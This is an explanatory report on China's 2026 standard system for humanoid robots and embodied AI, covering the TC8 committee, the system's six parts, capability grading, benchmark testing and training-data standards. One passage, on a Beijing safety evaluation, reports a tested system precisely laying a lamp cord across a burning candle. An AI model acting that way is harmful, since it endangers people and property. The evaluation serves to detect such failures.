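# The Six Parts of China's 2026 Standard System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied AI

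## What did China release in February 2026, and who wrote it?

The Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System (2026 edition) is a Chinese plan for the technical standards that makers and users of humanlike robots will need. A technical committee (TC8) of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees Chinese manufacturing and telecommunications, released it in Beijing on 28 February 2026. It sorts present and future standards into six parts: basic commonality, brain-like and intelligent computing, limbs and components, complete machines and systems, applications, and safety and ethics. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) called it the country's first national standard system to cover these robots' entire lifecycle and industrial chain, from part makers to operators.

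A standard is a document that fixes a requirement, a test or a term so that different firms do the same thing. A standard system is an ordered plan of which standards a field needs and how they relate, and it sets no technical requirements itself. For example, a standard for the joint where a robot's hand meets its arm could give the bolt pattern, the voltage, the data connector and the test that every hand must pass, and a factory could build to it. A standard system would only list that standard as needed, place it among the standards for limbs, and relate it to others, such as a vocabulary that defines "hand".

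Embodied AI, or embodied intelligence, is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body. It includes walking robots and warehouse arms that can look into a bin and work out how to grasp the objects inside, but not chatbots. The February system covers both humanoids and the wider field of embodied AI. 陈 (2026), in *加速技术迭代,筑牢安全底线,中国首个“人形机器人标准体系”出炉*, a report for the newspaper Global Times, gives the committee's reason through Liang Liang, TC8's secretary-general. He said that the humanoid is the typical benchmark product of embodied AI and its best carrier, and that the two depend on each other in technology and in business. Separate plans would probably also have duplicated much of the work, since a rule for recording training data or testing a camera module can apply to both wheeled and two-legged robots.

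Liang expects the system to lower the cost of cooperation between firms. China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026) excerpts similar remarks Liang made to the broadcaster CCTV, saying that common specifications and evaluation criteria should make components more interchangeable and stop companies from repeating each other's low-level research. Two robot makers gave examples at the February meeting. Peng Zhihui, co-founder of AgiBot, had analysed a large number of industrial tasks and found that touch mattered in nearly 80% of those that people do well and conventional automation does badly. Peng complained that tactile sensors still follow no standard technical route. Chen Jianyu, founder of Robotera, described a batch of robots in which a few walked poorly. After a long search, the engineers traced the fault to badly applied glue in the motors.

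It is less clear whether the industry is ready for common rules. Xinhua called 2025 China's first year of humanoid mass production, with more than 140 domestic manufacturers and more than 330 models. Xiong Youjun, one of TC8's deputy chairs, thought the first year might be 2026 instead. Zhao Tongyang, founder of the robot maker EngineAI, said the industry was still far from mass production because a model stays competitive for one or two years at most and suppliers are few. Standards written for such short-lived products can quickly become outdated. According to 陈, Liang's answer is a fast track for urgently needed standards and a mechanism for updating the system as the technology changes.

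The release took place at TC8's first annual meeting, known by the English initials HEIS. SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* reports that more than 120 research institutes, companies and industrial users helped with the drafting. (SESEC is the office of the standardization expert whom European standards bodies post to China.) TC8 also published a first list of 52 priority standards that still had to be written. Two initiatives accompanied the list, one for cooperation on managing the identities of humanoid robots and one for the safe development of the industry. Finished standards have come more slowly. 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026) reports that on 16 November MIIT published five standards under TC8's management.

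### The committee behind it

According to TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025), MIIT began planning the committee in 2024 and in November 2025 proposed 65 members for it, when it covered only humanoid robots. When the ministry formally set it up on 26 December, it had 76 members and its name included "embodied intelligence". SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* describes the committee's main task as writing and revising sector standards, which a ministry issues for its own industry. The Chinese Institute of Electronics, a learned society, runs the secretariat.

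Xie Shaofeng, MIIT's chief engineer, is the chair. Liang Liang, of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, is a deputy chair and the secretary-general in charge of daily work. The other four deputy chairs include Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot, whose companies sell humanoids. The remaining two, Xiong Youjun and Jiang Lei, lead state-backed humanoid innovation centres in Beijing and Shanghai. Three deputy secretaries-general come from research institutes under the ministry.

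More than half of the members work for companies, all of them Chinese-owned, according to SESEC. MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* extends beyond robot makers to the carmakers Chery and XPeng, the appliance makers Haier and Hisense, the retailer JD.com, China Southern Power Grid, and AI firms such as Baidu and iFlytek. Fourteen universities have a seat each. Some of these organisations are likely to buy robots, and operators and makers can differ over standards on applications and maintenance. Leading manufacturers also have a say over the criteria by which customers will judge their products. That is common in standards work, but here two competitors hold deputy chairs and foreign-owned firms have no seat.

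Sunny Cheung (2025) takes a darker view of the same membership in *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington that links the committee to both industrial policy and military modernization. Cheung points to members under US restrictions (SenseTime, Huawei, ZTE and China Mobile) and to universities with links to the Chinese armed forces, and argues that MIIT is using standards to build state security and procurement aims into the industry. All four companies are on the final list, but their membership is weak evidence of military purpose, because they are among China's largest technology firms and a civilian committee would have wanted most of them anyway. The fields of application in the ministry's own plan for the committee are factories, logistics, security patrols, disaster rescue, dangerous work, entertainment and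 home care. Cheung wrote ten weeks before the February release, so the analysis covers the committee and its expected direction and cannot show what the six parts contain.

TC8 divided its work among six groups, each matching one part of the system: general, limbs and components, brain-inspired and intelligent computing, complete machines and systems, applications, and safety. This match lasted less than five months, until the committee added a seventh group, for data, at its plenary session in Shaoxing in July 2026 (Ma, 2026). Yin Chengxin of the TC8 secretariat told the newspaper China Electronics News that the group was created because the existing ones left gaps in standards for collecting, governing and using data (杨, 2026). The February system has no separate data part. Its official summary puts the data lifecycle under computing, so the new group's responsibilities overlap with the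 computing group's.

Another body, the national artificial intelligence subcommittee SAC/TC28/SC42, was already drafting national standards on embodied AI, including documents on data quality, evaluation and trustworthiness. SESEC suspects that TC8 will complicate a rivalry that began in 2024, when MIIT created its own AI committee. TC8 and the subcommittee do have ties. Sun Chuanxing, one of TC8's deputy secretaries-general, is also the main liaison to the subcommittee's working group on embodied AI, and the institute that runs the subcommittee's secretariat supplies co-chairs for TC8's computing group. Robot makers may still have to follow two sets of committees to learn which rules are coming.

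### The six parts

The official summary describes each part in one sentence. The table follows the wording in *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (夏 and 胡, 2026), which CCTV published on the day of the release.

| Part | Official scope |
|---|---|
| Basic commonality | General and guiding standards that give the technology a basis for compliance as it develops |
| Brain-like and intelligent computing | Key standards for the "brain and cerebellum" of embodied AI and for intelligent computing, covering the whole data lifecycle and the training, inference and deployment of models |
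| Limbs and components | Key standards for humanlike torsos, arms, legs and feet, for dexterous hands, and for actuation, sensing and communication modules, as a guide to modular development |
| Complete machines and systems | Key standards for the complete machine, its system software and the coordination of software with hardware, as a basis for integrating the two |
| Applications | Standards for the development, operation and maintenance of humanoids and other embodied systems in different settings |
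| Safety and ethics | Standards that run through the industry's whole lifecycle and provide for safety and compliance |

In the Chinese industry, "brain" refers to a robot's high-level reasoning and planning, and "cerebellum" refers to its control of movement. Inference means running a model after it has been trained.

These six sentences vary widely in how specific they are. The one on limbs is almost a list of parts, so a standard for a robot hand clearly belongs there. The one on basic commonality could introduce nearly any field of technology. None of the six gives a figure, test or threshold, but a plan wouldn't normally include them.

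MIIT's first design, in its 2024 proposal for setting up the committee (*工业和信息化部人形机器人标准化技术委员会筹建方案*), had five parts: basic commonality, safety, complete machines and key technologies, parts and components, and applications. Three of these remain in the February system with little change in name. The larger change was to split "key technologies" from the complete machine. The complete machine now shares a part with system software, while computing, with its data and models, has its own part. The split seems to have happened in two steps, because SESEC's description of TC8's mandate already has six areas but still calls the second one "key technologies". Renaming that area after the brain and computing narrowed it, and sensing hardware is now grouped with the limbs.

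The 2026 system also names ethics alongside safety in the title of one part. The 2024 proposal's work plan already included early research on safety and ethics standards, but ethics did not appear in the five headings. Liang told Global Times that the drafters expected robots to be used on a large scale, entering ordinary homes and working close to people, and thought that social and ethical problems would inevitably follow.

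The plan's scope also grew. The 2024 proposal covered only humanoid robots, and the wider field of embodied AI was added when the committee was renamed.

### Which Chinese standards have legal force

The February system is a plan for individual standards and is not itself binding. A company's obligations depend on the standards written under the plan and the class of each. China's Standardization Law, in the revision that took effect in 2018, sets out five classes: national, sector, local, group and enterprise standards. It divides national standards into mandatory and recommended ones. China also issues a lighter type of national document, the guiding technical document, for fields where the technology is still changing.

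| Class | Usual mark | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | The State Council (China's cabinet) or a body it authorises | Binding: nobody may make, sell, import or supply a product or service that fails it |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T | The national standardization authority | Voluntary, with state encouragement |
| Guiding technical document | GB/Z | The national standardization authority | Reference only |
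| Sector standard | SJ/T for electronics, other letters for other industries | The responsible ministry | Voluntary |
| Local standard | DB | Provincial and some city authorities | Voluntary |
| Group standard | T/ | Societies, associations and industry alliances | Binding on members if they so agree, otherwise voluntary |
| Enterprise standard | Q/ | A company, for its own use | The company's own commitment |

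The law allows mandatory standards only for protecting health, the safety of people and property, national security, and the environment, and for meeting the basic needs of economic and social management. It also requires a product to meet a voluntary standard if the company publicly declares that it does, and a buyer can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract.

TC8 works mainly on sector standards, which by law can only be recommended. Any binding rule for humanoids must therefore be a mandatory national standard, and a ministry can propose such a standard and organise its drafting but cannot approve it alone. Yin said in August that TC8 had begun research on several mandatory standards. On 2 December 2026 MIIT took a formal step towards creating them. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that it would invite comments from 3 to 9 December on nine proposed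 mandatory standards, including one on the ethical design of humanoids and others on electrical and mechanical safety. These are only proposals to write standards, and they place no duty on manufacturers until the finished texts take effect.

### The August draft guideline

Six months after the release, the ministry published a draft under its own name, titled roughly "Guideline for Building the National Humanoid Robot Industry Standard System (2026 edition)". The public could comment on it from 25 August to 23 September 2026. According to 证券时报's *工信部就《国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南（2026版）》（征求意见稿）公开征求意见*, MIIT's Science and Technology Department organised the drafting. The guideline is easy to confuse with the February system because both are labelled "2026 edition" and use the same six areas. TC8 probably contributed to both, since its secretariat lists a construction guideline among the committee's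 products, alongside the system and the project list.

The title of the August draft mentions humanoid robots but not embodied AI. The draft also defines its subject, which the summaries of the February system do not. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) gives the definition of humanoid robots as a new generation of AI-driven intelligent terminals that have humanlike forms and capabilities and can autonomously perform complex tasks. Read strictly, this excludes a robot dog, which lacks the form. A humanlike machine that a person steers by remote control throughout, or a stage robot that only replays a fixed dance, may not count as autonomous. The definition does not say how humanlike the form must be, so it is unclear whether a humanlike upper body on wheels qualifies. All of these machines could still fall within the February system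 if they count as embodied AI, so the two plans differ in scope, although they share a basic structure.

The draft sets numerical targets for 2028, according to *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (周, 2026). By then, China should have completed at least 100 key standards in areas that include capability testing, key technologies, platforms and systems, applications and safety governance, and more than 200 companies should be promoting and applying the standards. The first target is about twice the number of standards on TC8's February list. It is easier to reach than that suggests because the draft counts more than 100 humanoid standards already in development or early research, although that figure includes work abroad. The second target exceeds the number of companies making complete humanoids in China in 2025, so unless many new makers appear, the ministry will need to include part suppliers, software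 firms or users. Neither target measures whether robots become safer or parts more interchangeable. On the wording Xinhua reported, a company could count towards the 200 without its products passing any particular test.

Some of the draft's planned content is more specific than anything in the February summary. The draft calls for a method of grading what humanoids can do, unique identifiers with coding and recognition rules, requirements for robots that work in structured and semi-structured factory settings, and assessments of social impact. 第一财经's editorial on the draft, *完善标准体系，引领人形机器人产业行稳致远* (2026), highlights provisions on open-source hardware and software, open interfaces and data sharing, and a plan to track international standards and seek mutual recognition with them. The editorial argues for common interfaces on the grounds that makers now have to start from scratch on every new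 product, and that having more than 140 makers multiplies the waste.

No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. A wait of some months would be normal. The same MIIT department's guideline for standards across the whole AI industry, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), was open for comment as a draft in the second half of January 2024. The final text followed later that year and has been translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Until the humanoid guideline is final, its definition and its targets for 2028 are proposals that the ministry can still change.

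## What does the basic commonality part standardize?

The basic commonality part covers the rules that the other five parts share for defining terms, classifying robots, grading their abilities and evaluating them. The official summary describes these standards only as "general and guiding", so this list is based partly on the August draft guideline. According to Xinhua, the ministry argued in that draft that the industry urgently needs common standards for terminology, interfaces, testing and evaluation.

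Makers of warehouse robots advertise how many items their robots sort in an hour, but they define and calculate the figure differently, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). In an invented example, maker A films its robot's best ten minutes, counts 100 items picked up and advertises 600 an hour. Maker B counts only items that reach the right bin, averages them over an eight-hour shift that includes charging, and advertises 450. If A's robot puts one item in ten in the wrong bin and spends a quarter of the shift charging, its rate by B's method is 405 an hour. A buyer who trusted the advertisements would choose the slower robot. To make the two claims comparable, a standard has to define a sorted item and set the length and conditions of the test.

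### Terms and classes

The February system did not include a vocabulary, and none of the five standards that MIIT published in November is a vocabulary standard. Existing definitions are in other documents. The largest set is probably in T/CIE 298-2025, a group standard on grading the intelligence of humanoids, which the Chinese Institute of Electronics released in May 2025. China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025) reports that it contains more than 100 technical terms.

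A new series of national standards is a second source of common terms. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that China's market regulator approved six of them, which take effect on 1 April 2027. One sets out general rules, including the terms and overall framework for the companion standards on perception, planning, movement and manipulation. Its subject fits the basic commonality part, but the series does not seem to be TC8's work, because a separate national committee for robotics manages at least the perception standard.

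Attempts to classify humanoids predate the February system. Tongji University's *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes two documents from Shanghai's humanoid innovation centre. One classifies and grades humanoid applications, and the other grades levels of embodied intelligence. The centre later helped write T/CIE 298.

Other standards have begun to build on these definitions. 上海市人工智能行业协会's *人形机器人数据集应用 第1部分* (2025), a draft standard for grading datasets of household tasks, cites T/CIE 298 as a normative reference, so its users also have to apply the relevant parts of T/CIE 298. An unclear term in a general standard can therefore cause problems in the standards that cite it.

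### The grading standard for humanoids

The clearest example of a basic commonality standard is SJ/T 12355-2026, *Humanoid robots: grading of intelligence capabilities*, one of the five sector standards of 16 November 2026, which took effect the same day. Its place in the system is fairly certain because *产业碎片化催生“通用语言”需求，Arm推出机器人能力分级框架* (李, 2026) reported in September that a sector standard based on T/CIE 298 had gone for review, with "basic commonality" in its title at that stage.

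The standard grades a humanoid on four dimensions. 中金在线 names them but does not define them, so the table uses the definitions China Daily gave for the 2025 group standard, which has the same four. The last two columns show how the scheme would apply to an imaginary robot that carries parts from shelves to an assembly line. The robot's levels are invented for illustration.

| Dimension | What it covers | The imaginary robot | Assumed level |
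|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and cognition | Acquiring and understanding information about the surroundings and the robot's own state, and reasoning from it | Recognises every part on its list, even in poor light, but not new parts | L3 |
| Decision and learning | Planning tasks and changing decisions as conditions change, with methods such as large models and imitation learning | Follows a fixed order of steps and stops if a shelf is empty | L2 |
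| Execution | Controlling joints and hands, balancing, navigating and carrying out complex actions | Walks steadily with a load and rarely drops anything | L4 |
| Collaboration and interaction | Communicating and working safely with people, other robots and the surroundings | Responds to a start button and halts when someone comes near | L1 |

The first two dimensions overlap. China Daily's definition of perception includes reasoning and judgment, and its definition of decision-making includes precise perception. If the imaginary robot walks past a part lying on its side, a tester could mark it down for failing to recognise the part or for failing to take a second look. The 2025 standard's 22 primary indicators may cover such cases, but if they don't, two laboratories might give the same robot different grades.

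The levels run from L0 to L5. 中金在线 gives no criteria for any of them, and China Daily wrote of the 2025 version only that intelligence rises from L1 to L5. L0, which is new, is probably meant for machines with no intelligence of their own, because the best-known scale of this kind, the engineering society SAE's scale for self-driving cars, also starts at zero, where the human does all the driving. A humanoid that a person controls throughout would then have a level, although it might not count as a humanoid robot under the August draft's definition.

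The humanoid standard is only partly comparable to the SAE levels for cars. An SAE level depends on how the driver and the system divide the driving and on where the system can work, not on how well the car drives. The humanoid standard grades several abilities at once, and a robot can be good at one and poor at another.

Scales published by two companies give some idea of what the levels could mean. Peng Zhihui of AgiBot proposed levels L1 to L5 in May 2026. Robots at his L1 and L2 mostly follow rules or use assisted skills, and the important change comes at L3, where a robot can act autonomously within a particular setting. The chip designer Arm published six levels, RL0 to RL5, in September. Arm links each use of a robot to the behaviour it needs and to technical requirements such as response time, memory and power. Neither scale replaces the official criteria, and a robot at L3 on Peng's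 scale may not be L3 under SJ/T 12355.

### When a robot is strong on one dimension and weak on another

The imaginary robot has levels of 3, 2, 4 and 1. If its overall grade is the lowest of the four, it is an L1 robot, the same grade as one that also walks badly. If the grade is the average, it scores 2.5, which doesn't show its weakness with people. A third option is to report all four levels and give no overall grade. 中金在线 mentions no rule for combining them.

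Reporting all four would probably help buyers most. The robot's L1 for interaction matters in a care home, but not in a factory that keeps it behind a fence. Research outside the Chinese system has also begun to rate capabilities separately. *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* (Jordan, Kraus and colleagues, 2026), a report from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, sets out separate maturity scales for different capabilities, starting with movement. *EBench* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robots that move about and handle objects, reports a profile instead of a single success rate. It labels 26 tasks along five dimensions of capability and four of generalization, and the leading models tested on it had distinct profiles. However, a maker can still advertise the best number in a profile and leave out the rest.

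A safety test from November shows that a robot system can plan precise movements and still fail to avoid danger. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with Tsinghua, Peking and other universities, built an evaluation with more than 20,000 test cases. A large model writes the problems. The system under test reasons about each one and produces a video of the action it would take, which both a model and human graders score. In CCTV's *聚焦应用安全 具身智能评测体系发布* (2026), two systems are told to lay a lamp's power cord across a burning candle. One does not move. The other picks up the cord and places it on the candle with what CCTV calls very precise and perfect movements, but scores zero because the action is dangerous.

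The second system would do well on execution and badly on decision-making, so averaging the four dimensions would give it a middling grade. The academy instead treats the dangerous choice as disqualifying, which is the better rule for safety because more precise movement doesn't make a fire less likely. The 2025 group standard contains what China Daily calls a general safety baseline. If the sector standard kept it, a robot may have to meet a minimum before its levels count.

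### A second grading document, for all embodied AI

China has also been preparing a national document on grading. It began as project 20252043-Z-469, *Artificial intelligence: intelligent grading of embodied intelligence*, under the national AI subcommittee SAC/TC28/SC42. It covers more than SJ/T 12355 because it is not limited to humanoids. Its status is lower because it is a guiding technical document, as the Z in the project number indicates.

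SESEC lists the project as cancelled, but Gasgoo reported on 21 October 2026 that a national guiding document with an almost identical title had reached the approval stage, the last step before publication. Gasgoo's report is more likely to be current, because SESEC's undated list evidently comes from earlier in the year. The list still shows a document on data quality as being drafted, although the first part of that document had been published by September, according to 中金在线's *具身智能有了国家标准* (2026). The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center also told 李 on 10 September that national work on grading embodied intelligence was under way.

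So the grading document itself has very probably not been dropped. The status of the original project number is less certain. SESEC may have recorded it wrongly, or the authorities may have cancelled the first project and registered the work again. Gasgoo gives no project number, and its information seems to come from Daimon Robotics, a company that helped draft the document and has a reason to present it as a success. Approval also doesn't mean the document has been published. The first two national guiding documents on embodied AI, released in September, both concern data rather than grading.

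Once the national document appears, a humanoid could receive one grade as a humanoid and another as an embodied AI system. This matters only if the levels don't match, because a maker could then choose the more flattering grade, and the buyer of a sorting robot would again be comparing unlike numbers.

Hu Yanping, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, told 李 that the spread of grading schemes reflects a contest for influence over the industry. Hu said that whoever leads the drafting has a chance to get its own technical approach accepted as one of the options. The Beijing centre illustrates the risk because it led the work on T/CIE 298 and also has its own robot, Tiangong Ultra, which won a 100-metre final at this year's humanoid games in 8.64 seconds. There is no sign that the centre designed the grading scale to favour Tiangong, and the drafters of the 2025 standard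 included the competing makers UBTech and Unitree. Arm says it does not want to replace existing standards.

### How testers measure ability

A laboratory needs a test to assign a grade, and the planned national document on testing is *Guidelines for embodied intelligence evaluation*, project 20255547-Z-469. SESEC lists the same AI subcommittee as its drafter. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which runs that subcommittee's secretariat, has also released the first version of EIbench, its Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method. SESEC does not describe the tasks in EIbench or the abilities the guidelines will cover, so it is unclear whether either follows the four dimensions of SJ/T 12355.

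Much more is known about YD/T 6770-2026, a sector standard on benchmark testing for embodied AI that took effect on 1 June. Another institute under the ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), drafted it with more than 40 other organisations, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026). As 郭 (2026) explains in *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善*, the standard covers tests in simulation and in the real world, and regulates how testers set up the environment, build the task library, run the test and calculate the results. The two sorting claims lacked these details.

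CAICT ran a large test of this kind between 20 September and 26 October. 第一财经's *中国信通院人工智能所发布具身智能基准测试工业场景专项评测结果* (2026) reports 147 tests and 3,234 rounds on real machines, covering seven industrial tasks, seven open-source models and three robot bodies. Since 7 × 7 × 3 is 147, each model apparently attempted each task on each body, about 22 times. This design helps separate model faults from hardware faults. The model is probably at fault if it fails on all three bodies where others succeed, while the hardware is the more likely cause if every model fails on one body.

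Individual buyers have begun to use such tests too. In July a chemical plant in Shangyu, in eastern China, began using a four-legged inspection robot after CAICT certified it. 冯, 孙 and 朱 (2026) report in *化工领域首张具身智能基准测试证书落地上虞* that testers checked whether the robot could measure temperatures accurately in the heat, read corroded gauges and free itself from narrow gaps. They ran each test at least 20 times, and the robot completed 92.5% to 95% of its tasks in areas such as perception and action.

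Twenty runs is a small sample for judging a robot that will work in a dangerous place. A robot that succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts scores 95%, but by the usual statistical estimate its true success rate could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. A laboratory would need several hundred runs of each robot to distinguish one that fails once in twenty attempts from one that fails once in ten.

A completion rate alone also doesn't determine a robot's level, because 95% on easy tasks may show less ability than 60% on hard ones. Someone would have to specify which tasks an L3 robot must complete, under what conditions and how often. TC8 plans to connect its standards with testing and certification, according to 中金在线. For now, a maker can probably grade its own robot, and China Daily presented the 2025 standard partly as a reference for companies declaring capabilities. The Standardization Law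 still holds a company to what it declares.

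## What does the brain-like and intelligent computing part standardize?

The brain-like and intelligent computing part covers the software that turns a command into movement, and the data and models behind that software. Suppose someone tells a humanoid to pick up the cup beside the sink. The "brain" interprets the words, finds the right cup in the camera image and plans the steps: walk to the counter, reach, close the hand, lift. The "cerebellum" turns each step into angles and forces for the joints, and keeps the robot upright as the arm stretches. If the cup starts to slip, the cerebellum has to tighten the fingers within milliseconds, whereas the brain can take a second to choose a cup.

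In some newer robots, a single vision-language-action model does the brain's job and some of the cerebellum's. It takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements directly. A standard with separate requirements for the brain and cerebellum would be hard to apply to such a robot.

In this part's name, "brain-like" very probably means the robot's control intelligence, whatever kind of computer runs it. *China introduces a standard framework for humanoid and embodied intelligence* (Yang and Guo, 2026) translates the term as "brain-inspired computing", which engineers normally use for chips and programs modelled on neurons. The official summary mentions neither. It refers to the "brain and cerebellum", terms the ministry has also used for ordinary software. According to Xinhua's *实景实训行动启动 人形机器人加速开启“作业模式”* (2026), a June notice on training robots in real workplaces called for "brain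 and cerebellum" model algorithms that cope better with disturbances. In Chinese policy documents, "intelligent computing" usually means computing capacity for AI.

### Two chains: data and models

According to the summary, this part standardizes the full data life cycle, from recording to deletion, and model development and use, from training through inference to deployment.

Training uses many recorded attempts at a task to adjust a model until its predicted movements resemble those in the good attempts. CAICT's *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), a study of the sites where robots practise and people record the results, describes two common stages. Developers first train the model on large, varied recordings, often of people, and then on a smaller set from the robot that will use it. Deployment installs the model on that robot, and inference is the model predicting movements each time the robot faces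 a new situation, such as a new cup. Robots at work also record new attempts, including failures, which developers can use for more training. AgiBot and a Shanghai research institute built a system that continuously collects these recordings and trains on them. Its average score on the steps of long tasks was nearly 50% higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

Robot developers can't download most of the data they need, because text and video from the internet rarely include joint angles or contact forces. CAICT cites an estimate that a breakthrough robot model would need about 1.1 trillion tokens, the small units in which a model processes data. A robot that produces 24 tokens a second for two hours a day, 300 days a year, produces about 52 million a year. At that rate, collecting 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 21,200 robots one year, or nearly 13 million hours of recording. The estimate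 assumes a model with 55 billion parameters and a ratio of data to model size that comes from language models and may not hold for robots.

The supply of training data appears to be catching up with demand. CAICT expects China's training grounds to record on the order of ten million hours in 2026, but warns that much of this is not ready for training. *数据短缺,具身智能遭遇“成长的烦恼”* (管 and 张, 2026) gives much lower figures, putting worldwide demand for high-quality data at about 1.2 million hours and industry output at 250,000 to 300,000 hours a month. If all that output were good enough, it would meet the demand within five months. The estimates are hard to reconcile because the industry has no common definition of a usable hour.

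### Managing training data, from recording to destruction

SJ/T 12354-2026, *Humanoid robots: training data management requirements*, is one of the five TC8 standards that took effect on 16 November. 中金在线 lists the stages it covers: collection, preprocessing, labelling, quality evaluation, storage, transmission, circulation, use, security and compliance, destruction, and continuous improvement. The list includes no numerical limits, so current practice is the best guide to the problems at each stage.

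Teleoperation is one of five data collection methods that CAICT compares. Xinhua's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* (2026) describes a humanoid that copies the movements of Chen Wenhai, a 23-year-old wearing a headset, to grind coffee beans, lift a cup and pour hot water.

| Method | What it records | Cost | Difficulty of fitting the data to a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
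| First-person video | What a person sees while working | Low | High |
| Handheld gripper or sensor glove | The path and grip of a person's hand, sometimes touch | Low | High |
| Motion capture | Movements of a person's body or hands | Medium | Medium |
| Teleoperation | A robot's own sensors and joints while a person controls it | High | Low |
| Robots at work | Successes, failures and human interventions on the job | Highest | Low |

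A large teleoperation site spends about 275 yuan per usable hour of data, and a small one can spend several thousand. The cheaper methods also need skilled operators. If someone folds a shirt with a handheld gripper the way people usually do, the recording may be useless for training.

Preprocessing removes damaged recordings and aligns the camera, joint and touch data in time. Even well-known datasets have problems here. *具身智能训练场 机器人“上课”忙* (贾, 2026) reports that users have downloaded RoboMIND, the Beijing humanoid centre's open dataset, more than 20 million times. According to CAICT, an Alibaba team checked whether RoboMIND's commands matched the robot's recorded movements, and 81% of the data from one type of arm failed. This result covers only part of the dataset, but a user who skipped the check could train a model on mismatched data.

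Labellers then mark what happens in each recording and when. One site may divide the cup task into "reach", "grasp" and "lift", while another writes a sentence for each stretch of time. Either scheme can work, but combining the two datasets means relabelling one of them. Labellers on the same project can also disagree. 上海市人工智能行业协会's *人形机器人数据集数据标注* (2025), the explanatory note to a draft group standard, set out to address this problem. At the Beijing centre, AI does most of the labelling and checking, and people do a small share.

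Quality is harder to standardize. Some sites throw out every recording that breaks the operating instructions, and others keep the clumsy ones. Developers increasingly want failures too, because a recording of a cup slipping and the robot catching it can teach a model to recover. Buyers have started to set their own limits. *高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), the Beijing economy and information technology bureau's list of datasets that organisations want, includes one request for no more than 2% defective data and another for 99% accuracy. Liu Lei, a project manager at the Beijing centre, told 贾 that only training results can define high quality. On that view, a dataset could meet these limits and pass every check in a standard but still teach a model very little, for example because it shows the same cup in the same place 10,000 times.

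A separate sector standard, YD/T 6771-2026, deals specifically with the quality of embodied AI datasets and how to evaluate it. 黄, 孟 and 杨 (2026) report in *财经聚焦｜超70家启用，“机器人学校”正加速落地* that CAICT drafted it with more than 40 organisations and that it would take effect on 1 November. It came through MIIT's AI committee, not TC8. Within about two weeks, dataset producers got two sector standards that cover quality evaluation. The two can complement each other if TC8's standard covers the process and YD/T 6771-2026 covers the evaluation of the finished dataset, as their titles suggest.

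Storage and transmission are difficult mainly because of the volume of data. *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites a teleoperation setup with colour and depth cameras that produces about 185 megabytes a second, or roughly 670 gigabytes an hour. Circulation, which includes sharing and selling, raises legal questions because the site's owner, the robot's maker and the person who performed the task may all claim rights in a recording. CAICT found no settled way to divide those rights. SJ/T 12354 aims to strengthen data tracing, which would at least let a buyer see where a recording came from.

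The standard also covers data privacy and destruction. Home recordings can show faces and rooms, and factory recordings can reveal how products are made. Destroying a file removes it from one disk, but customers may already have copies, and any model trained on it still contains information from it. A rule on destruction therefore requires good records of who received the data and which models used it.

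### Training grounds

SJ/T 12353-2026, *Humanoid robots: technical specification for building training grounds*, sets requirements for construction principles, functional zones, layout, equipment, data collection, communication networks and safety protection, according to 中金在线. It is meant to connect data collection, model training, simulation and tests on real robots in a loop.

For example, a robot might lift dry mugs reliably but drop wet glasses. Testers at the site trace the fault to training data that includes few wet objects. Collectors then record lifts of wet glasses in different sizes and positions, and developers retrain the model. They test it in simulation, where dropping a glass does no damage, and then on the real robot. If it now fails with wet plastic cups, the teams repeat the process.

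The Beijing centre's site works much like this. It has nearly 6,000 square metres of training space, more than 30 typical scenes and over a hundred robots. In one scene, a humanoid learns to pick up a tray and weigh out a fixed amount of powder. Staff break each task into steps before recording and send faulty recordings back to the collectors. Once a model is running on a robot, problems that arise in its work are fed back into the data system to guide the next round of recording.

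Simulation makes the loop cheaper. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate from self-driving cars of about $180 for an hour of real recordings and $2.20 for an hour of comparable simulated data. The gap may differ for humanoids. Simulators also model soft or slippery objects poorly, so real tests remain necessary. *Beijing's Shijingshan district kicks off the third phase of its humanoid robot training center* (Guo and Wang, 2026) reports that the district added simulated data and high-precision touch recording.

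CAICT found that most sites can collect, clean and label data, but some leave training and testing largely to the companies that buy the data. These sites can't easily tell whether their recordings improve a robot. They also tend to record the same easy tasks, such as folding clothes and tidying tables, while few attempt harder ones, such as pulling tangled wet laundry from a washing machine and hanging it up. A Shanghai company that runs its own training ground co-wrote the study, which makes the criticism more credible.

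The layout standard came too late to guide much of this construction. By the end of June, more than 70 sites had opened and another 46 were under construction or planned. The standard can help new sites leave room for testing and older sites add it, but it won't bring in customers. CAICT calculates that a site that cost 50 million yuan would need more than three years to recover the money, even if it sold all of its 100,000 hours each year.

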